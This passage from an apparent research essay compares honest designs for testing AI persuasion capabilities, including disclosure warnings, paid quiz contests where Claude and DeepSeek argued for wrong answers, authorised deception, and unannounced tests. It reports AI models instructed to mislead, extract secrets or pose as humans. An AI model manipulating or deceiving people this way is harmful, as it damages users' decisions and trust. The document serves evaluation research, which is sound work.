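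| Costello and colleagues, *Just the Facts* | No mention of the aim | 10.9 points | 9.1 points | 16%, not significant |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, stronger warning | No mention of bias | 1.20 on a 0–4 scale | 0.86 | 28% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, full card | A campaign is behind the chat | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | About half |

In these studies, telling people about an AI's aim or bias removed between about a seventh and a half of its persuasive effect. The reduction was larger when the warning was specific, and no study found that disclosure eliminated the effect. The studies covered eBooks, policies and mistaken beliefs, and their chatbots mostly used facts to argue, so the range may not apply to a chatbot that lies to people about their savings.

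A loss of this size can change a test's verdict. Suppose the threshold is a shift of 10 points and a developer tells every participant what the chatbot is for. If the test measures 7 points and disclosure removed 16 per cent of the effect, the true effect is about 8 points and the model is below the threshold. If disclosure removed half, the true effect is 14 points and the model is above it. A result of 12 points would be easier to interpret, because a model that exceeds the threshold with warned participants would almost certainly exceed it with people who had not been warned.

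The null results for short labels don't show that a full explanation would be harmless. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same card design for both disclosures, but the short label did nothing and the full text halved the effect. A label may have no effect because people already know what it says or don't read it, or because it leaves out the part that would worry them. The same caution applies to consent forms, since a line about "mild persuasive language", like the one in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, is closer to a label than to a page that names the AI's position and quotes its instructions.

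### When informed participants are the realistic ones

Supporters of honest tests can reply that warned participants may resemble real users more than unsuspecting ones do. If people outside the study know they are talking with an AI, a test that hides this measures a situation that rarely occurs.

The reply is strong for AI disclosure. Almost everyone in the UK trial recognised the chatbot without a label, and since 2 August 2026 Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that a later amendment delayed only certain duties under the article. According to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's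 worldwide turnover.

A developer that tests its own branded assistant, or a customer-service bot built on its model, can therefore tell participants they are talking to an AI without making the test less realistic. The same is true of tests of companion apps whose users have chosen to talk with a machine.

The reply is much weaker when applied to the AI's aim. Article 50 requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, but not that it has instructions to promote a product or a policy. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out, EU rules on political advertising require advertisers to identify themselves but don't cover chatbots. A shopping assistant that favours whichever brand pays most can comply with Article 50 while its users know nothing about the payments. Telling participants the aim is realistic only where real users know it too, for example when a debt collector's chatbot asks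 for a payment or a campaign openly offers an AI that argues for its candidate.

Even then, a participant in a study may be more alert than a real user. Participants in the UK trial had to stay on the disclosure card for at least ten seconds. Someone who uses an assistant every day may stop noticing its banner within a week, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of disclosure may weaken with repetition. But they also required participants to complete at least two rounds of conversation, while a real user who sees such a card can close the window before the chatbot has made its case.

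The reply fails for hidden bots. The posters on r/ChangeMyView saw no label, and a fraudster who uses a model to pose as a grandson in trouble won't add one to comply with Article 50. A test of these threats has to estimate how people respond when they believe they are dealing with a person who has no reason to deceive them.

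## Consented designs and what each one loses

Full disclosure can remove a large part of an AI's effect, but researchers can withhold some information without using a cover story. People can play for money against a partner that may lie, agree to be misled within limits, or agree to a test without knowing when it will come. Each design loses some validity in a different way. This section compares them by how much they hide from participants, starting with contests that hide almost nothing.

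### Open contests

In an open contest, participants accept, much as poker players do, that their partner may try to mislead them, and they earn more if they don't fall for it. The researchers don't need a cover story, because participants already know from the rules why someone might lie.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has run large contests of this kind, which Anna Gausen describes in the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*. About 16,000 people played social deduction games, in which players try to work out who is hiding something. They had an incentive to withhold information from an AI partner, so they must have known that their partner could be one. Gausen calls AI systems superhuman at extracting secrets. She doesn't say what else the players knew, such as whether the AI had instructions to extract their secret. Some players may have talked freely because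 they thought their partner was human. If so, the result reflects skill at passing as a person as well as skill at persuasion.

Hiding the AI altogether is difficult. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), 44 people played the hidden-role game Avalon alongside AI players they hadn't been told about. The researchers ran two games at once so that each player could see six people in the room, and asked for consent only afterwards. Some players still noticed the AI players.

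Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) describe their rules in full in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid 888 people for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone, and the others chatted with a persuader, either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They told quiz takers that the partner could be "another human participant or an AI" and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Both statements were true, but they left quiz takers unsure whether their partner was a person or an AI.

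| Partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent right, so Claude's misleading arguments lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, even though participants knew the advice might be bad and lost money by following it. A second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, found a similar drop, from 75 per cent to 58.

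People also became wary quickly during the quiz. Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success at arguing for right answers didn't fall significantly. The change was sharpest among people who had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They chose Claude's answer 60.5 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise.

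That drop means Claude's influence fell by roughly half, from about 23 points to about 11, measured above the level of agreement expected from someone who ignored the partner completely. That person would still agree with the partner about half the time, because it argued for each side equally often. Some of the drop may be because people who see through a bad argument know more to begin with. But seeing through a human persuader made no significant difference later, so prior knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

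An open contest can't measure the effect on people who suspect nothing, because everyone in it has a reason to be on guard. The questions are also about things people don't much care about, and being talked out of a trivia answer is not the same as being persuaded to change your politics or move your pension. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) raised the stakes by paying people over $70 for each three-hour game of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, against the AI Cicero. But the players knew the purpose of the study. They also came from Diplomacy forums, and regular players of that game are probably much harder to fool than the average saver.

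These losses mostly make the AI look weaker. If a model can mislead alert people who are paid to resist, it can probably mislead people who aren't alert. Success in a contest is therefore good evidence of a dangerous capability, but failure is much weaker evidence of safety.

### Real products and payments

To test decisions about savings or health, a developer has to replace the quiz with things for people to decide about. Google DeepMind invented most of these in its test of Gemini 3 Pro. The table lists what Akbulut and colleagues showed participants, with an honest substitute for each item.

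| In the study | Honest substitute | What the substitute loses |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to an invented non-profit | Donation to one of several real groups on that side | Some people support the policy but dislike the groups |
| Petition linked to the invented partners | A link to a real petition, sent after the debriefing | Asking for a link is a weaker commitment than signing |
| "Beta test" of a finance or health platform | "You will make some decisions with an AI's help" | People may pay more attention to the AI |
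| Invented funds and a replay that never ran | Real funds without names or dates, paid at their past returns | Researchers can't set the risks and returns as they like |
| Offer of a talk with a financial or health adviser | A real call for one in twenty of those who ask, chosen at random | A small chance of a call may attract people who don't want one |
| Invented supplements and credit for a trial | Two harmless products, such as earplugs and an eye mask for sleep | Nothing risky for the AI to recommend |
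| Invented reviews and analysts' views | Real reviews, or arguments without a source | The cards may be less convincing |
| A ban on leaving the browser window | Free searching, which the researchers record | Some people will find the other side's arguments |

Free searching arguably makes the test more realistic, and most of the other substitutes only add some noise or expense.

The petition is harder to make honest, because a genuine one could affect real politics. If a company's chatbot talks thousands of people into signing it, the company has interfered in a public debate, even if it only wanted to measure persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues had the AI argue for each policy with some people and against it with others, but the two effects would cancel out only if the AI was equally persuasive in both directions. Sending the petition link after the debriefing avoids interfering in this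 way, because participants know what the AI was doing before they sign anything.

The same approach works for money. Researchers can record a donation or an investment, debrief the participant, and then let her change it before they pay out the money. They couldn't tell her that her first decision was final, whereas Akbulut and colleagues told people that their investment strategy was locked. People may choose a little more casually without being told that a decision is final, but nobody loses money because of a chatbot's manipulation.

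Honest substitutes work worst in health, where participants chose between a more effective supplement and one with milder side effects. Replacing the supplements with earplugs avoids the danger of recommending a real pill, but a model that can sell earplugs may not be able to sell a risky drug. For such products, researchers can tell people that the choice is hypothetical, but can then measure only what people say they would do.

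### Several tasks, one of them real

Economists often ask participants for several decisions and pay for one, chosen at random. Bardsley (2001), in *Control Without Deception*, adapts this practice to replace deception. Participants face several scenarios and know that some are fictitious, but not which ones.

Bardsley studied how people react to others' contributions to a shared fund. The economist Joachim Weimann had studied this in 1994 by deceiving participants about what others had paid in. Bardsley used fictitious contributions without lying about them, and the results were similar to Weimann's. People were at least as generous when they knew nothing about the others as when they were responding to high contributions. The similarity is encouraging, but it isn't a direct test, which would randomly assign people to the deceptive or the honest version.

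A persuasion test could use the idea as follows.

1. Tell the participant that she will make five investment decisions, each after a chat with a different AI adviser.
2. Tell her that in one round the description of the funds and the adviser is true, and that her pay depends on that round alone. The descriptions in the other four may be false.
3. Introduce every adviser as an AI with instructions to help her.
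4. Make this true in the paid round. In the other four, instruct the AI to push a particular fund.
5. Reveal the real round at the end, and pay her for it.

A participant can lose money only in the real round, so it makes sense for her to treat every description as true. She has heard false descriptions, but she knew that most of them might be false. Manipulative advisers appear only in rounds that don't count, so she can't lose money to them.

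The weakness is that trust doesn't follow this logic very well. People can easily choose *as if* a fund were real, but it is harder to feel relaxed with an adviser when four of the five introductions may be false. A participant who distrusts all five will resist the manipulative ones more than an ordinary customer would. The stakes also shrink, since a $10 investment with a one-in-five chance of being real is worth only $2 on average. The quiz takers also became harder to mislead over ten short questions, so the later rounds would probably understate the effect.

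Using two rounds would help with the stakes and the learning, but half the conversations would then be with an honest adviser. The method also doesn't work for political opinions, because an opinion on immigration, unlike an investment, can't be made to count only if the round is real.

### Authorised deception

Authorised deception lets researchers keep an ordinary cover story. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) proposed wording for the consent form in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*. The proposed form states that "the investigators have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study", that an independent committee has checked that the main risks are described accurately, and that participants will receive an explanation at the end.

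Miller and colleagues think the American Psychological Association's conditions for deception leave out the choice to refuse a deceptive study. A person who would refuse never gets the chance, because nobody tells her that the study is deceptive. Debriefing her later doesn't restore that choice, just as compensation for an injury doesn't mean there was no negligence. Miller and colleagues also have a good answer to researchers who worry that telling volunteers about the deception beforehand would put them off. Volunteers who are put off didn't want to be deceived, which is a reason to doubt that researchers should have been deceiving them in secret.

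The other worry is that the notice will change the results. Martin and Katz tested this in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, with 40 adults recruited on a university campus. Half of the participants had read and heard the notice proposed by Miller and colleagues. The researchers told everyone that they were testing a new painkilling cream, which was really a moisturiser. While people were getting used to the cream, the researchers secretly lowered the heat on the treated skin so that the cream seemed to work. They then applied the same heat to skin with the fake painkiller and skin with an ordinary cream.

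On a pain scale from 0 to 10, the fake painkiller reduced pain by 1.05 points among people who had received the notice and by 1.40 points among those who hadn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and Martin and Katz conclude that the notice doesn't affect the size of the placebo effect. With 20 people in each group, the study was too small to support that conclusion. The effect was a quarter smaller with the notice, and by a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95 per cent interval runs from an effect 1.6 points smaller with the notice to one 0.9 points larger. Researchers would need about 500 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a reduction of a quarter, which is a large sample for a pain laboratory but not for an online persuasion test.

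The evidence on how people reacted to the notice is more useful. Nobody in either group declined to take part or withdrew their data. Of those who got the notice, 90 per cent said it made them curious, 30 per cent anxious and 5 per cent angry. Afterwards, 19 of the 20 were content to have been warned, and several said they would have felt angry or cheated without the warning. But 17 of the 20 people who hadn't been warned were content with that too, and none of them reported the anger that the warned group had imagined. People may approve of whichever procedure they went through, particularly when the person asking is the one who deceived them.

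Miller and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that also found that warning participants about deception made no difference. In one, the researchers told some psychology students that a few experiments involve deception, then threatened all the students with electric shocks that never came. In the other, 68 students judged responsibility in a rape case after reading a true or a false account of the verdict. Half had read beforehand that they might be "purposefully misinformed". Miller and colleagues point out that psychology students may expect deception whether or not anyone mentions it.

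These experiments are not much like a conversation with a chatbot. Of the people who read Martin and Katz's notice, 85 per cent wondered what the researchers had misdescribed. In a pain laboratory, that could have been the cream, the heating device or the purpose of the questionnaires. Nine of the 20 people who read the notice suspected that the cream wasn't a real drug, compared with seven of the 20 who had no notice. In a persuasion test, participants would most naturally suspect the chatbot, and those who did might argue with everything it said, much as suspicious participants in most of the older conformity experiments resisted the group.

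A developer can measure this loss without deceiving anyone. It would leave the AI's aim out of everyone's instructions and tell a random half of participants that some details are being withheld until the end. If the chatbot is equally persuasive in both halves, the notice doesn't affect the result and there is no reason to leave it out.

### Consent to a test at an unknown time

A notice probably affects participants most when it comes just before the conversation, so researchers can get consent weeks earlier and leave the date open. Mystery shopping works similarly when staff know that one of next month's customers will be an inspector.

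World Bank economist Berk Özler argues in the bank's *(Mis)Leading from Behind (the Scene)* that such visits aren't deceptive if everyone knows the probability of getting one. He compares them to a drug trial, in which patients know that they may receive a placebo. The researchers also have to do what they announced. If they tell people that observers will visit some polling stations at random and then send none, they have lied.

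Medicine has long used this method. Actors visit clinics posing as ordinary patients, and researchers record how the doctors perform. According to *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients* (2025), the practice has spread widely in education, research and efforts to improve care. *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error* estimates that cases were at least 1.5 to 2.3 times more difficult for doctors when the actor came unannounced. This is a rough estimate from a reanalysis of existing data, and diagnosis differs from persuasion, but doctors who know they are seeing an actor apparently look harder for what the actor is hiding. People who know that a chatbot is part of a test might do the same.

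Volunteers would agree that an AI may contact them at some point in the next eight weeks and try to influence a decision. The consent form would set limits, such as no health advice and no loss above $5, and the researchers would debrief each person within a day of the contact. In a phishing test with the same design, volunteers agree to receive a fake scam message at an unknown time, and the researchers count how many respond.

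This is the only consented design in which the AI could pose as a human stranger in someone's daily life, so it comes closest to the hidden bots on r/ChangeMyView. It also has drawbacks that a single online session doesn't.

- **Volunteers may be unusual.** People who are confident that they can spot a scam have less reason to refuse, while someone who lost money to one last year may want nothing to do with the study. Researchers should also exclude people who could be badly upset. Those who remain may be harder to persuade than the people a fraudster would pick. Researchers can offer the study to an existing panel and compare those who accept with those who refuse, but they can't learn how the refusers would have reacted.
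- **The test can interfere with real life.** A volunteer may ignore a genuine message from her bank because she thinks it is the study. Or she may reply to a genuine scam because she thinks it is harmless, which is worse. The researchers would need a contact point where volunteers can check a message before they act on it, and people who use it will drop out of the measurement.
- **The outcomes carry little information.** The researchers can't ask for an opinion just before the contact without giving it away, so they mostly have to count who did what the AI asked. Telling a success rate of 10 per cent from one of 13 per cent takes about 1,800 people in each group.

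It also isn't clear how long people stay on guard after signing up. The quiz shows that people grow warier over a few minutes of contact with a misleading AI, but not how fast that wariness fades when nothing happens. The study could measure this by choosing each volunteer's test date at random. If the AI succeeds with 8 per cent of people two days after sign-up and 12 per cent at both three and seven weeks, signing up is probably no longer making people warier by the third week. If the rate is still rising at the end, the true rate for unsuspecting people is higher than any the study measured.

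### A small deceptive group

All of these designs leave some doubt about how people would respond without a warning. One proposal is to run a large honest test and deceive only a small, randomly chosen group, to learn how far the honest test's result is from what would happen without a warning. For example, researchers might tell 3,000 people that the chatbot will argue for one side and tell 300 others that it is neutral. They would fix the size of the second group beforehand, debrief everyone in it and check that the debriefing worked.

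Miller and colleagues suggested a similar comparison for placebo research. They would randomly assign patients to authorised or traditional deception to find out whether the notice biases the results. If it does, they think researchers and ethics committees should weigh the bias against the importance of letting people decide for themselves.

The main argument for such a group is that it measures the gap directly. Without one, researchers have to borrow an estimate from studies that used different warnings, topics and models. Using such a group also deceives far fewer people than giving everyone a cover story. If the gap proved stable, a developer could measure it once and apply the correction to later models without deceiving anyone again.

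But a deceived group of 300 people is too small for a precise correction. Suppose the chatbot moves opinions by 9 points in the honest group and 12 in the deceived group. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 3. If first opinions predict final ones well (a correlation of 0.8), adjusting for them reduces the margin to about 1.8 points. The estimate would then be that the warning removed between 10 and 40 per cent of the effect. Deceiving 3,000 people would narrow the range to about 19 to 31 per cent, but that is no longer a small group.

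Reusing the correction is also risky. A warning may reduce a lying model's persuasiveness much more than an honest model's, so a correction measured on last year's model could be badly wrong for this year's. The developer would have to keep repeating the deception with the models it worries about most. A cap limits how many people the researchers deceive, but each of the 300 is still deceived.

Often the comparison group doesn't need to hear anything false. Researchers can tell 3,000 people what the chatbot is for and not mention its purpose to the rest, roughly as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did in their UK trial. A false statement adds information only when silence can't reproduce the threat, for example when a fraudster's chatbot insists that it is a human with nothing to sell. Özler would allow deception in economics only after reviewers accept that no honest design will do and that the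 benefit outweighs the harm to participants and later researchers, which is close to Cooper's conditions. Under that rule, researchers would have to run the honest test before adding a deceptive group, and then run a new honest group alongside it so that they could assign people to the two at random.

### Comparing an honest result with a threshold

Whether a developer needs any of this depends on how the result of the honest test compares with the threshold. In an invented example, the threshold is a shift of 10 points on a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, and participants are told what the chatbot is for. We assume that demand effects can move the result by up to 3.25 points in either direction, and that the warning removes between 0 and 30 per cent of the true effect.

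As before, *m* is the measured effect, *e* the true effect and *d* the demand effect. If *w* is the share that the warning removes, then

*m* = (1 − *w*) × *e* + *d*, so *e* = (*m* − *d*) / (1 − *w*).

The true effect would be lowest if participants were as helpful as possible and the warning did nothing, and highest if they were as contrary as possible and the warning removed 30 per cent.

| Measured effect | Lowest true effect | Highest true effect | Compared with the threshold of 10 |
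|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 − 3.25, or about 0 | (3 + 3.25) / 0.7 = 8.9 | Below |
| 9 | 9 − 3.25 = 5.75 | (9 + 3.25) / 0.7 = 17.5 | Unclear |
| 20 | 20 − 3.25 = 16.75 | (20 + 3.25) / 0.7 = 33.2 | Above |

On these assumptions, a result below 3.75 is safe and one above 13.25 is over the threshold, however participants reacted to the warning, so only the middle result requires more information.

Published figures can replace some of the assumptions. The 3.25 points correspond to the 0.13 standard deviations that de Quidt and colleagues found with weak wording. The 30 per cent is only illustrative and looks too low for a detailed warning, since the UK trial found a loss of about half. Zero is still a sensible lower limit, because the smallest losses in other studies were not statistically significant. For demand effects, Woodley and colleagues also give a smaller limit of about 1.3 points.

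| Measured effect | Demand up to 3.25 points, warning removes 0–50% | Demand up to 1.3 points, warning removes 0–50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 12.5 | 1.7 to 8.6 |
| 9 | 5.75 to 24.5 | 7.7 to 20.6 |
| 20 | 16.75 to 46.5 | 18.7 to 42.6 |

The high result stays above the threshold with either set of figures. The low result stays above it only if demand effects are as small as Woodley and colleagues found, and they studied warmth towards a group, with no AI arguing for a side. Sampling error widens every range. With 1,000 people in each group, it adds about 2 points of uncertainty in either direction, which in the worst case puts the low result in doubt even in the first table.

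A developer with a result of 3 could therefore learn a lot from more participants and a better estimate of demand effects. It could get that estimate by telling randomly assigned groups to expect large or small changes, as de Quidt and colleagues did. None of this requires a false statement.

A result of 9 is harder to settle. Even if demand were at most 1.3 points and the developer knew that its warning had removed between 10 and 20 per cent of the effect, the true effect could be anywhere from 8.6 to 12.9. A deceived group might narrow that range but still leave it spanning the threshold. A policy like Google DeepMind's calls for safeguards when the evidence leaves this kind of doubt, so the developer would add them unless it thought they were burdensome enough to justify deceiving people for a chance of avoiding them.
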